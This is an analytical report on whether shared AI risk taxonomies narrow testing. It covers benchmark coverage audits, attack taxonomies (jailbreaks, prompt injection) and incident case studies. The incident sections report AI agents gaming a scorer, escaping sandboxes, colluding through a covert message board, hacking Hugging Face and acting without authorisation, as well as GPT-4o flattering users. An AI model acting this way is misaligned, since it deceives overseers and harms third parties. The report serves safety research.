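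The reason for this stability is unclear. The team's rule is to change the categories when a risk doesn't fit them, so the original ones may have been good. But they are also very broad. "Lack of capability or robustness" could cover almost any new way for a system to fail, and a coder with a spreadsheet of 600 new risks has some incentive to fit each one into an existing category, much as people did with the car fault trees.

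Other researchers' work may make MIT's categories harder to change. By April 2026, the MIT team had worked with CSET to map more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents onto several taxonomies, including one for risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A major change to the categories could mean redoing that work. But a mapping like this also provides most of what someone would need to make a crosswalk to another list.

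The EU's list went through several drafts before it became final in July 2025. The first draft had a section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks", and the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) let participants comment on that section alone. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned readers not to treat unchanged parts as permanent, since they might not have been revised yet. By March 2025, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had an appendix recommending how the EU's AI Office should review and adapt the Code.

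The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the experience with pollutants and psychiatric diagnoses is a guide, the four compulsory risks were easiest to change before the Office gained that power.

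The EU's list is less rigid than the EPA's for two reasons. The Code often expects signatories to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, so tests for a listed risk can improve without changing the text. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, including major disruption to critical infrastructure, whether or not the cause was on a list, which should give officials evidence of what the list has missed. European lawmakers have also shown that they can reopen the underlying law. They published the AI Act in July 2024 and had amended it by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They may find it harder to agree on a fifth compulsory risk.

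The White House can act faster still, because it needs only an executive order. It went from an order to a finished framework in about two months. The 2023 executive order, from a previous president, covered risks in all four of AIR 2024's main branches, including harm to workers. That order had a different purpose, since it gave instructions to many federal agencies, while the framework sets up one kind of test. Still, the earlier list didn't bind the later administration. A list that a president can replace this easily is unlikely to lock anyone in, but it also gives companies little reason to invest in tests for it.

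The documents provide little evidence of lock-in so far. None of them shows users turning down a better list because switching would be too difficult. Most of the lists are less than three years old, and their owners have revised several of them. The EU's group of four risks is the most likely to become locked in, because a regulator backs it and developers are arranging their own frameworks around it.

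AI systems that help build their successors may provide an early test of how the lists handle a new risk. In a letter to Burnham in late November 2026, the AI Security Institute warned that companies were already using AI this way and that it seemed to be speeding up development. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, called the result "a new risk of loss of control". If it is classed as loss of control, it already falls under one of the EU's four risks, so the list needs no amendment. A developer could then assess loss of control with its existing tests, which may not measure whether its model can speed up AI research.

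## Audits of what AI safety tests cover

In a coverage audit, researchers map existing tests onto a list of risks to see which risks have tests. Audits from 2025 and 2026 all report large gaps. The size of the gaps depends on which tests the auditors counted and which list they used.

### Mostly familiar risks

The broadest audit, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), covers 210 safety benchmarks. It sorts them using the Rumsfeld matrix, which classifies risks by whether testers are watching for them and whether anyone has good evidence of how they happen.

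| | Well understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| Testers watch for it | Known knowns: 170 benchmarks | Known unknowns: 33 |
| Testers don't watch for it | Unknown knowns: 5 | Unknown unknowns: 2 |

A test that tries a fixed set of familiar jailbreaks on a chatbot covers a known known. GPTFuzz, which alters old jailbreaks to find new ones, covers a known unknown, because its makers expected new jailbreaks without knowing what they would look like. Unknown knowns are problems that specialists have documented but safety testers neglect, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Unknown unknowns are failures nobody had foreseen. One of the two benchmarks in that group is by Perez and colleagues, who had a language model write the test questions. They found several failures, including sycophancy, the fault in the city council's chatbot.

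The counts are rough. One author coded each benchmark and another reviewed the result, so independent codings exist only for a ten-item trial. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two fairly similar jailbreak tests, ended up in different groups. But coding errors are unlikely to explain an imbalance this big. If a fifth of the 170 benchmarks coded as known knowns belonged elsewhere, known knowns would still make up 65% of the sample.

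The figure of two is harder to interpret. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, and it is hard to write one for a failure that nobody has imagined. Once somebody discovers a failure, later benchmarks for it count as known knowns, so even a field that discovered new failures every month would have few benchmarks in the last group. Yu and colleagues also searched only for papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract, which leaves out much of red teaming, where unforeseen failures are more likely to turn up. They stopped adding benchmarks when new batches no longer showed new patterns, which is a sensible way to find common patterns but could miss rare ones.

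Official lists don't appear to be the main reason benchmarks concentrate on known risks. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, so at least 91 of the 170 known-known benchmarks don't. Their makers may have picked up harm categories by reusing earlier datasets, as many of the researchers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did. But well-understood risks are also easier to write questions about, with or without a list.

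Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out.

Yu and colleagues also checked one benchmark in detail, which was based on AIR 2024's list of prohibited uses. It fully met 7 of the 37 items on their checklist for benchmark designers, partly met 15 and missed 15. It did well on documenting coverage because its makers had compared three earlier benchmarks with their own list and found that the most comprehensive covered 71% of the 45 categories. It did worse on discovering new risks because it had no continuous red teaming and no way for outsiders to contribute. The detailed list made gaps in other benchmarks easy to see but was little help in finding risks that no government or company had written down.

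### What the auditors counted

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions, and each question could count towards several capabilities or propensities.

| Entry in the EU's Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
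| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

The questions come from only six benchmarks, so they don't show that nobody tests whether AI systems can escape human control. About 70% of the questions come from four tests of general knowledge and reasoning. One of these, MMLU, is a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects and supplies 115,700 of the questions. It was not designed to test whether a model would evade its supervisors. Most of the remaining questions come from BBQ, a test for social bias.

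Prandi and colleagues wanted to audit the tests that leading developers cite in public, because regulators and the public can see those. They acknowledge that developers also commission specialised tests, often in confidence. This scope is reasonable, but they didn't apply it consistently. In their own survey of five developers' documents, they listed tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. They left those tests out of the six they audited, though including them would probably have raised the CBRN count of 17. They also included Humanity's Last Exam, although it appeared in none of the documents.

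Public tests for the missing capabilities exist. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists six benchmarks on autonomy and control, all from 2025 or 2026. One, RepliBench, has 86 tasks related to self-replication, and others test for sabotage under supervision and resistance to being shut down. Yu and colleagues' sample includes two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Prandi and colleagues' zeros for these capabilities are probably right for the six benchmarks they chose, but not for AI testing as a whole.

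The large counts can also mislead. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, because the audit treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Another 813 questions supposedly test whether a model's values match people's, but most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

Prandi and colleagues checked the AI judge against experts on 597 questions. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a random sample of that size would have only about a one in twenty chance of including any of the 17 CBRN questions, so the check provides almost no evidence about whether the judge can recognise questions on rare subjects.

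The result also depends on how the auditors group the entries. The Code has no mapping from its capabilities and propensities to its four compulsory risks, so Prandi and colleagues wrote one. They counted hallucination and bias questions towards harmful manipulation, which gave that risk 88.2% of all the questions. Counting only the questions on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people would have given it 0.3%.

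A year later, a public dashboard had tests for all four compulsory risks, including loss of control. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) graded 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. They used the same four EU risks as Bench-2-CoP but made their own mapping, linking each benchmark to specific harms with help from the MIT AI Risk Repository and then linking those harms to the EU's risks. They acknowledge that coverage is still uneven.

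Their results also show that the number of questions is a poor measure of the quality of testing. They reworded each question in several ways and placed it in a realistic work scenario. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 72 out of 100 for safety, but scored 36 when only the worst answer to each question counted. Across the 18 models, the drop ranged from about 15 to 37 points. Some drop was inevitable, because the worst of several varying answers is always below their average. A human reviewer also judged that about a sixth of the sampled rewrites had changed the harm being tested. Still, a model that passes one version of a question may fail another, and a coverage audit would count the risk as tested either way.

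Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. The sample was small, and the answers were self-reported, so they may overstate how well people understood the scores.

### A quarter or four-fifths

The way a list divides up risks can change an audit's result as much as the choice of tests. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks built an attack taxonomy from 932 studies. An AI model extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks, and merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct ones. The researchers placed the taxonomy's 507 entries in a matrix of 24 cells. Its rows are what the attacker wants, and its columns are roughly how the attack gets past the model's defences.

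They then read the documentation of three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, to see which cells each one tests. The numbers below are taxonomy entries.

| Attacker's goal | Override instructions | Persuade or deceive | Disguise the request | Use images or sound | Plant instructions in outside material | Manipulate the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get harmful answers | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
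| Hijack the system's tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Extract private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench tests the four tested cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test the other two cells, although Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells. The six benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%, and only 4 if the partly tested cells don't count.

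The six tested cells contain 409 of the 507 entries, so coverage by entries is about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, which gives 25%, because the number of entries reflects how much researchers have studied an attack and not how dangerous it is. That is a good objection to the 80%, but counting cells gives equal weight to a cell with 125 known attacks and a cell with none, and nobody has shown that those are equally dangerous either. The entries also aren't a neutral count of published attacks, since the team wrote 106 of them for attacks it found in none of the papers, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation.

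The empty bottom row is better evidence of a gap, because no way of grouping the columns would fill it. Researchers already know about these attacks, since 49 of the papers mention ways to disrupt a service. One attack made models use up to 46 times as much text in their reasoning, which costs the operator money, and another made responses a hundred times slower. Existing benchmarks mostly score what a model writes or does, whereas a benchmark for disruption would also have to measure time and cost. That difficulty could explain the empty row even if nobody had written a shared list.

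A risk that one taxonomy omits can also be the main focus of another team's tests. MLCommons excludes indirect prompt injection from its jailbreak taxonomy, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo test for it almost exclusively.

The same study found that, without a common vocabulary, one attack can go by many names. GCG, a well-known automated search for strings of characters that get past a model's safeguards, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Another attack, AutoDAN, has 11. A reader who sees two names for the same attack could easily think researchers had tested two different attacks. Shared names would make gaps in testing easier to see, because repeated tests of the same attack would no longer look like broad coverage.

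### Four tests, four rankings

Li and colleagues studied tests for AI agents, which can use tools and act on their own as well as answer questions. They found 40 such benchmarks, up from two in 2023, and ran 12 models through four of them. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench gives an agent a target it can meet by breaking ethical or legal rules. The table shows five of the 12 models, and higher scores mean less safe behavior.

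| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

To measure how far the tests agreed, Li and colleagues used Kendall's *W*:

*W* = 12*S* ÷ [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

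Here *m* is the number of tests, *n* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the tests and the average total. *W* is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a *W* of 0.10. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a judgement about which model is safer.

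The tests measure different risks, so there is no obvious reason to expect their results to agree. A model that refuses harmful requests may still follow planted instructions. InjecAgent also barely ranks the models, because ten of the 12 scored 0.00.

A bigger doubt is that the AgentDojo column may be reversed. Three leading models never fell for planted instructions on InjecAgent but always did on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, and note that AgentDojo ranked the models similarly in four of its five settings. But a reversed score would produce the same pattern in every setting. Li and colleagues calculated the column by subtracting AgentDojo's "security" score from 1, so it is correct only if a high security score means that the attack failed.

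Reversing the AgentDojo column could change the conclusion. Recalculated from the published scores and adjusted for ties, *W* is about 0.19 with the column as published and about 0.56 with it reversed. Unrelated rankings would seldom produce a value as high as 0.56. With the column reversed, Grok 4.20 would be the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests. Until somebody checks the raw results, the unstable rankings are weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict one another.

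The study's count of what the 40 benchmarks cover doesn't depend on those scores. Li and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into ten kinds of risk and found at least three mainly devoted to each of nine kinds. No benchmark was mainly devoted to the tenth, robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request. Emmerson and colleagues' rewritten questions now test something close to this consistency.

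Even well-covered categories can be tested narrowly. Nine benchmarks deal mainly with risks from interactions between multiple agents, but all nine use simulated settings with a limited set of tools.

### Why a gap doesn't reveal its cause

None of these audits has a comparison group. They count tests at one point in time, so they can't show what testers would have covered without a shared list. All six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP came out before the EU's Code was final, so the Code can't have caused their gaps. One of them, MMLU, dates from about 2020, when few people would have thought it worthwhile to test a language model for self-replication.

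Earlier lists could still have played a part. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT test only cells that HarmBench also tests. Their makers may have worked from the same idea of what an attack is, or many people may have independently worried about chatbots giving harmful answers, which was the most visible problem when researchers built these benchmarks.

Auditors can seldom see a gap in the tests without a second list to compare them with. Prandi and colleagues needed the EU's Code to notice that nothing in their collection dealt with evading oversight. Iyer and colleagues based their four rows on STRIDE, an older scheme that security engineers use to think through threats, and the row for disrupting a service revealed how few papers covered that threat. The audits are therefore evidence both for and against taxonomies, because they show that tests built on one list miss things that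 another list can reveal.

The second list has omissions too. The Code's 22 capabilities and propensities have no separate entry for sycophancy, so Bench-2-CoP couldn't have reported that sycophancy tests were missing. Iyer and colleagues' matrix, like the other attack taxonomies, leaves out failures that need no attacker. Li and colleagues mention sycophancy only as one of several behaviours under goal misalignment, a category that has four benchmarks. All three audits could therefore show no gap even if no test covered the fault in the council's chatbot.

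Sometimes tests reveal a gap in the taxonomy. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether planted instructions can make an agent leak private information, but the taxonomy has no entries for this kind of attack. Iyer and colleagues attribute this gap to the papers they collected. An auditor who treated the taxonomy as complete would have thought those tests unnecessary.

Li and colleagues found one gap from reports of real incidents, without using a second list. When an agent's working memory fills up, the software may summarise it and drop a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this.

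Despite the gaps, the auditors mostly recommend more standardisation. Iyer and colleagues want standard identifiers for attacks, and Li and colleagues want a common set of eight to ten benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues suggest either a single benchmark built around the EU's categories or several specialised ones. These changes would probably make results easier to compare and fill some of the known gaps. But if testers all built their next benchmarks from the auditors' lists, those benchmarks would all miss whatever the lists leave out.

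### A before-and-after study

Researchers could get better evidence of whether a shared list of risks changes what teams test for by following the same teams before and after some of them adopt one. They would choose a broader list to measure against, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains, and add a category for tests that fit none of them. They would have to finalize this list before looking at the data, or they might unconsciously choose categories that make the adopters look bad. Coders would then sort each team's tests into these categories without knowing when the team ran them or whether it had adopted the shared list.

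The main outcome would be the number of different failures each team tests for that are not on the shared list. The researchers would compare how this number changed in the two groups:

Effect of the list = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose both groups start by testing for 10 unlisted failures on average. Two years later, adopters test for 12 and non-adopters for 16. The effect is (12 − 10) − (16 − 10) = −4. This would be evidence of narrowing, even though an audit of the adopters alone would record an improvement from 10 to 12.

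The study would have to report the number of listed and unlisted failures, not only their shares. If a team goes from testing for 20 listed and 10 unlisted failures to testing for 60 listed and 10 unlisted, the unlisted share falls from 33% to 14%. But the team may have added tests for listed failures without dropping any others. That would count as narrowing only if similar teams without the list had expanded their tests for unlisted failures.

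The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A company might adopt a ready-made list because it is already cutting its testing budget, and researchers could then wrongly attribute the cuts to the list. With several years of data from before adoption, they could check whether the groups were already changing differently. Non-adopters may also read the list and copy parts of it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

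A before-and-after study of an early list is difficult because so little data predates the list. HarmBench came out in February 2024, and Iyer and colleagues' collection has only three papers from the first half of 2023, compared with 305 from the first half of 2026. Between late 2023 and early 2026, attacks meant to get harmful answers fell from 92% to 74% of the distinct attacks in their collection in each half-year, while attacks that hijack a system's tools rose from 5% to 16%. HarmBench covers only the first kind, so its popularity didn't stop researchers from studying the second. But agents were also spreading during those years, and with no comparison group, nobody can tell whether the shift would have been faster without HarmBench.

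The EU's Code has a longer baseline period, because the leading developers had published test results for years before it became final. But most major developers signed it, so there are few non-adopters to compare them with. Developers also publish only some of their tests, so a change in their reports after the Code might reflect a change in what they disclose rather than in what they test.

Researchers could also study what happens when a list is expanded. If MLCommons adds its planned test for bias to AILuminate, they could check whether testing for bias increases more among AILuminate's users than among other developers. A sharp rise only among its users would suggest that the omission had discouraged them from testing for bias. If they were already testing for it, the omission had not left a gap in their testing.

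## AI incidents compared with the tests that preceded them

Until somebody runs a before-and-after study, reports of real failures offer a rougher check, because some of them record which tests a developer had run beforehand. A failure can relate to those tests in four ways:

- The risk was on no major list.
- The risk was on a list, but nobody tested for it.
- Testers looked for the risk and missed it.
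- Somebody noticed the problem, and the organisation carried on anyway.

None of the best-documented AI incidents is clearly of the first kind, in which the risk was missing from the lists, and some fit more than one description. This suggests that omissions from lists are not the main reason for AI incidents.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fed their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

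OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before such a release. Automated tests covered skills such as maths and coding, and the model's personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. A small number of users then tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks".

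None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI knew about the risk, since its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Outside the company, Perez and colleagues had already used model-written questions to find sycophancy.

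Some of the expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good scores and happy users, and launched the update. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considers this decision the biggest mistake in the episode.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will tend to do well on such a test, however many users take part.

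The GPT-4o episode is poor evidence that risk taxonomies narrow what testers notice, because testers noticed a problem even without a sycophancy category. They lacked a name for it and a score to compare with the other test results. A sycophancy test with a pass mark might have provided both, so a longer list of risks would probably have helped. However, the testers' complaint was vague, and its importance is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if testers had felt uneasy about most of them, ignoring their concerns this time was more reasonable than it looks.

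Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. The second change could do more to catch unlisted failures, since a tester's objection can stop a launch before anyone has written a category for the problem.

### Emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies

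In the same account, OpenAI said people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. The company had long tested answers about suicide and self-harm. It was still researching emotional reliance, in which a user becomes unhealthily attached to a chatbot, and had not made it part of the release process.

After launching GPT-5 that August, OpenAI was still working on emotional reliance, mental-health emergencies and sycophancy. In October it announced that its standard safety tests for future models would include emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide. The concerns covered in the announcement included psychosis and mania. Emotional reliance was also a listed risk that had gone untested. It fits under the subdomain for overreliance and unsafe use in MIT's collection.

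Outside pressure probably hastened the change. HODL FM reported that a California couple had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide. But suicide was already among the tested risks, so if the parents are right, the existing test missed a failure, and the two new categories address a different gap. OpenAI had also begun researching emotional reliance before the lawsuit, so it might eventually have tested for it anyway.

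Having a category for reliance doesn't guarantee that a test measures it well. OpenAI says its new reliance test uses an AI model to grade whether an answer breaks the company's own policy on unhealthy attachment. A person could come to depend on a chatbot through months of answers that each comply with the policy. Platformer points out that nobody agrees yet on what healthy use of these products looks like, which makes it hard to say what the test should count.

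### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. OpenAI intended each AI agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data.

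METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks so that they could fool the scorer. Many had tasks impossible to complete honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

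Hacking was on every major list of AI risks, and the harm came from a test for it that OpenAI was running at the time. The test, ExploitGym, measured whether agents could hack a target they had been given, but not whether they would hack other people's computers without permission.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. In this part of the incident, testers missed a risk they had looked for. Escape was already a familiar concern, and the UK's AI Security Institute had published a benchmark for it in March.

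**Collusion.** The EU's Code already listed collusion with other AI systems as something developers should consider. Researchers had built tests for related problems, such as the simulated multi-agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues found. But OpenAI describes no earlier test of whether supposedly separate agents would find each other, so apparently nobody had tested for collusion in the setting where it happened. OpenAI measured the agents' unauthorised communication only after the break-in, from training records, and found that the rate had risen during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible.

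A progress report by METR (2026) had already found similar conduct in June, when agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to complete them. The surprise was that hundreds of agents could pool their work across separate tests.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared service they had been using. The security team rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the board. Testing resumed, and agents had a new board running the same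 day.

"Overruled" fits the June decision but is too strong for what happened in May, because the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, while in the GPT-4o episode it was on the testers who had doubts.

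OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on these evaluations. The reasoning contained many such signs. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and others called it unethical and refused. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using the investigation's findings.

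### A similar failure at the UK's testing institute

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Its agents had been working on a hacking challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

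AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's sandbox benchmark therefore couldn't have given much warning, because an agent that is already allowed online doesn't need to escape. AISI did know that agents misbehaved in these tests, since it had reported on 21 July that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

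Most of the actions came from another company's model, in a test that another organisation had designed. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore less likely to have been peculiar to OpenAI's training or to ExploitGym.

### Risks that testers caught in time

In a more encouraging case from OpenAI's August account, the company said its next model, Astra, might have "cyber-critical" capabilities, and it tightened its safeguards before releasing the model. OpenAI tests for hacking, among other severe risks, before major launches and uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The recent break-in must have made everyone more alert, but OpenAI gives Astra's capabilities as a separate reason for the new precautions.

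AISI has caught problems too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that its tests of leading models before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The figure comes from the annual report of the government department responsible for AISI, which has an interest in showing that the institute works, and it doesn't indicate how serious the vulnerabilities were. But AISI has tested for chemical, biological and hacking risks since at least 2024, so having a stable list of risks probably helped it find these vulnerabilities.

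Successes like these are easy to undercount because a vulnerability that a developer fixes before launch may get only a line in an annual report. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research wrote 91 pages about the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

### Do lists follow the latest incident?

Testers' own lists did change after each of these failures, usually within a few months.

| Events | What testers added | When |
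|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy tests before release, at OpenAI | Announced on 2 May 2025 |
| Growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice, and a lawsuit | Emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies, at OpenAI | October 2025 |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | A test of whether a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, at OpenAI | By 26 August 2026 |
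| AISI's incident, July 2026 | Simulations of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, at AISI | By 28 September 2026 |

Following the latest incident is partly sensible, because a failure that has happened once may well happen again, as AISI discovered within weeks. Not every entry is a response to a recent incident, however. In 2024 METR found that companies' safety policies already mentioned autonomous replication and automated AI research, because people expected those risks and not because of a famous accident.

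Shared risk lists changed less. The EU finished its Code three months after the GPT-4o episode without a separate entry for sycophancy. In October 2026 MLCommons built its new jailbreak benchmark on AILuminate's hazards, which also omit sycophancy. These omissions are consistent with lock-in but don't prove it, because a jailbreak test has little reason to cover a fault that needs no attacker, and the Code requires developers to look for risks beyond its fixed entries. The clearer difference is that OpenAI could add a test to its own process without anyone else's agreement.

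The incidents of 2026 have also changed views about when to test. On 12 October AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially with risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The evidence supports this, since OpenAI's agents were already using message boards during training in May and both break-ins happened during evaluations. Slattery and colleagues found, however, that most lists of AI risks concentrate on what happens after release.

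Others reached similar conclusions that autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants tighter controls on training, also listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap in Britain's rules.

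AISI hopes that the best practice it develops with companies will later inform formal standards. If it does, the people writing those standards will clearly remember the events of summer 2026, and may concentrate on agents that hack their way out of tests. Development could also go wrong less visibly, for instance if a model sabotaged the safety research it was helping with, which AISI had been testing for in April. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one, and expects its guidelines to change.

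### How far to trust the case reports

OpenAI wrote the only full account of how it tested GPT-4o, and it also set the limits of the outside investigation into the break-in. METR could examine events from 26 June to 13 July 2026, and nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were outside the agreed scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The evidence that staff noticed the problem early therefore comes from OpenAI. It is probably true, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing admission, but there may have been other warnings that OpenAI didn't mention.

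METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, which also had the right to remove non-public information. METR admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents.

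How a case is classified also depends on the list used. GPT-4o's flattery seems to fall outside AILuminate's hazards but within OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour. MIT's database is so long that someone who already knows what went wrong can nearly always find a matching entry, so the first of the four outcomes looks rarer than it would have to a tester beforehand.

A handful of cases can't show how common each outcome is. As with the older hazard lists, a failure that nobody noticed would have left no report.

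## Ways to keep a shared taxonomy open to new risks

The owners of a shared risk list can link it to other lists, sort its entries in more than one way, revise it on a schedule, or set aside testing time for failures that aren't on it. Any of these might reduce narrowing or lock-in while keeping some of the benefits of a common list. Economists have studied links between rival standards since the 1980s, but there is little direct evidence for any of the four methods in AI testing.

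### What a converter did for electricity

A crosswalk between two risk lists resembles the rotary converter, which could turn direct current into alternating current or the reverse. Thomas Edison's company began supplying direct current in 1882, and George Westinghouse introduced a rival alternating-current network in 1886. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, dates the converter's patent to 1887.

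The converter worked in both directions, but it helped alternating current much more than direct current. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991) examines how it helped alternating current expand and drive out direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910. Railways and factories could run their existing direct-current equipment on power from an alternating-current network, so they didn't have to replace it all at once.

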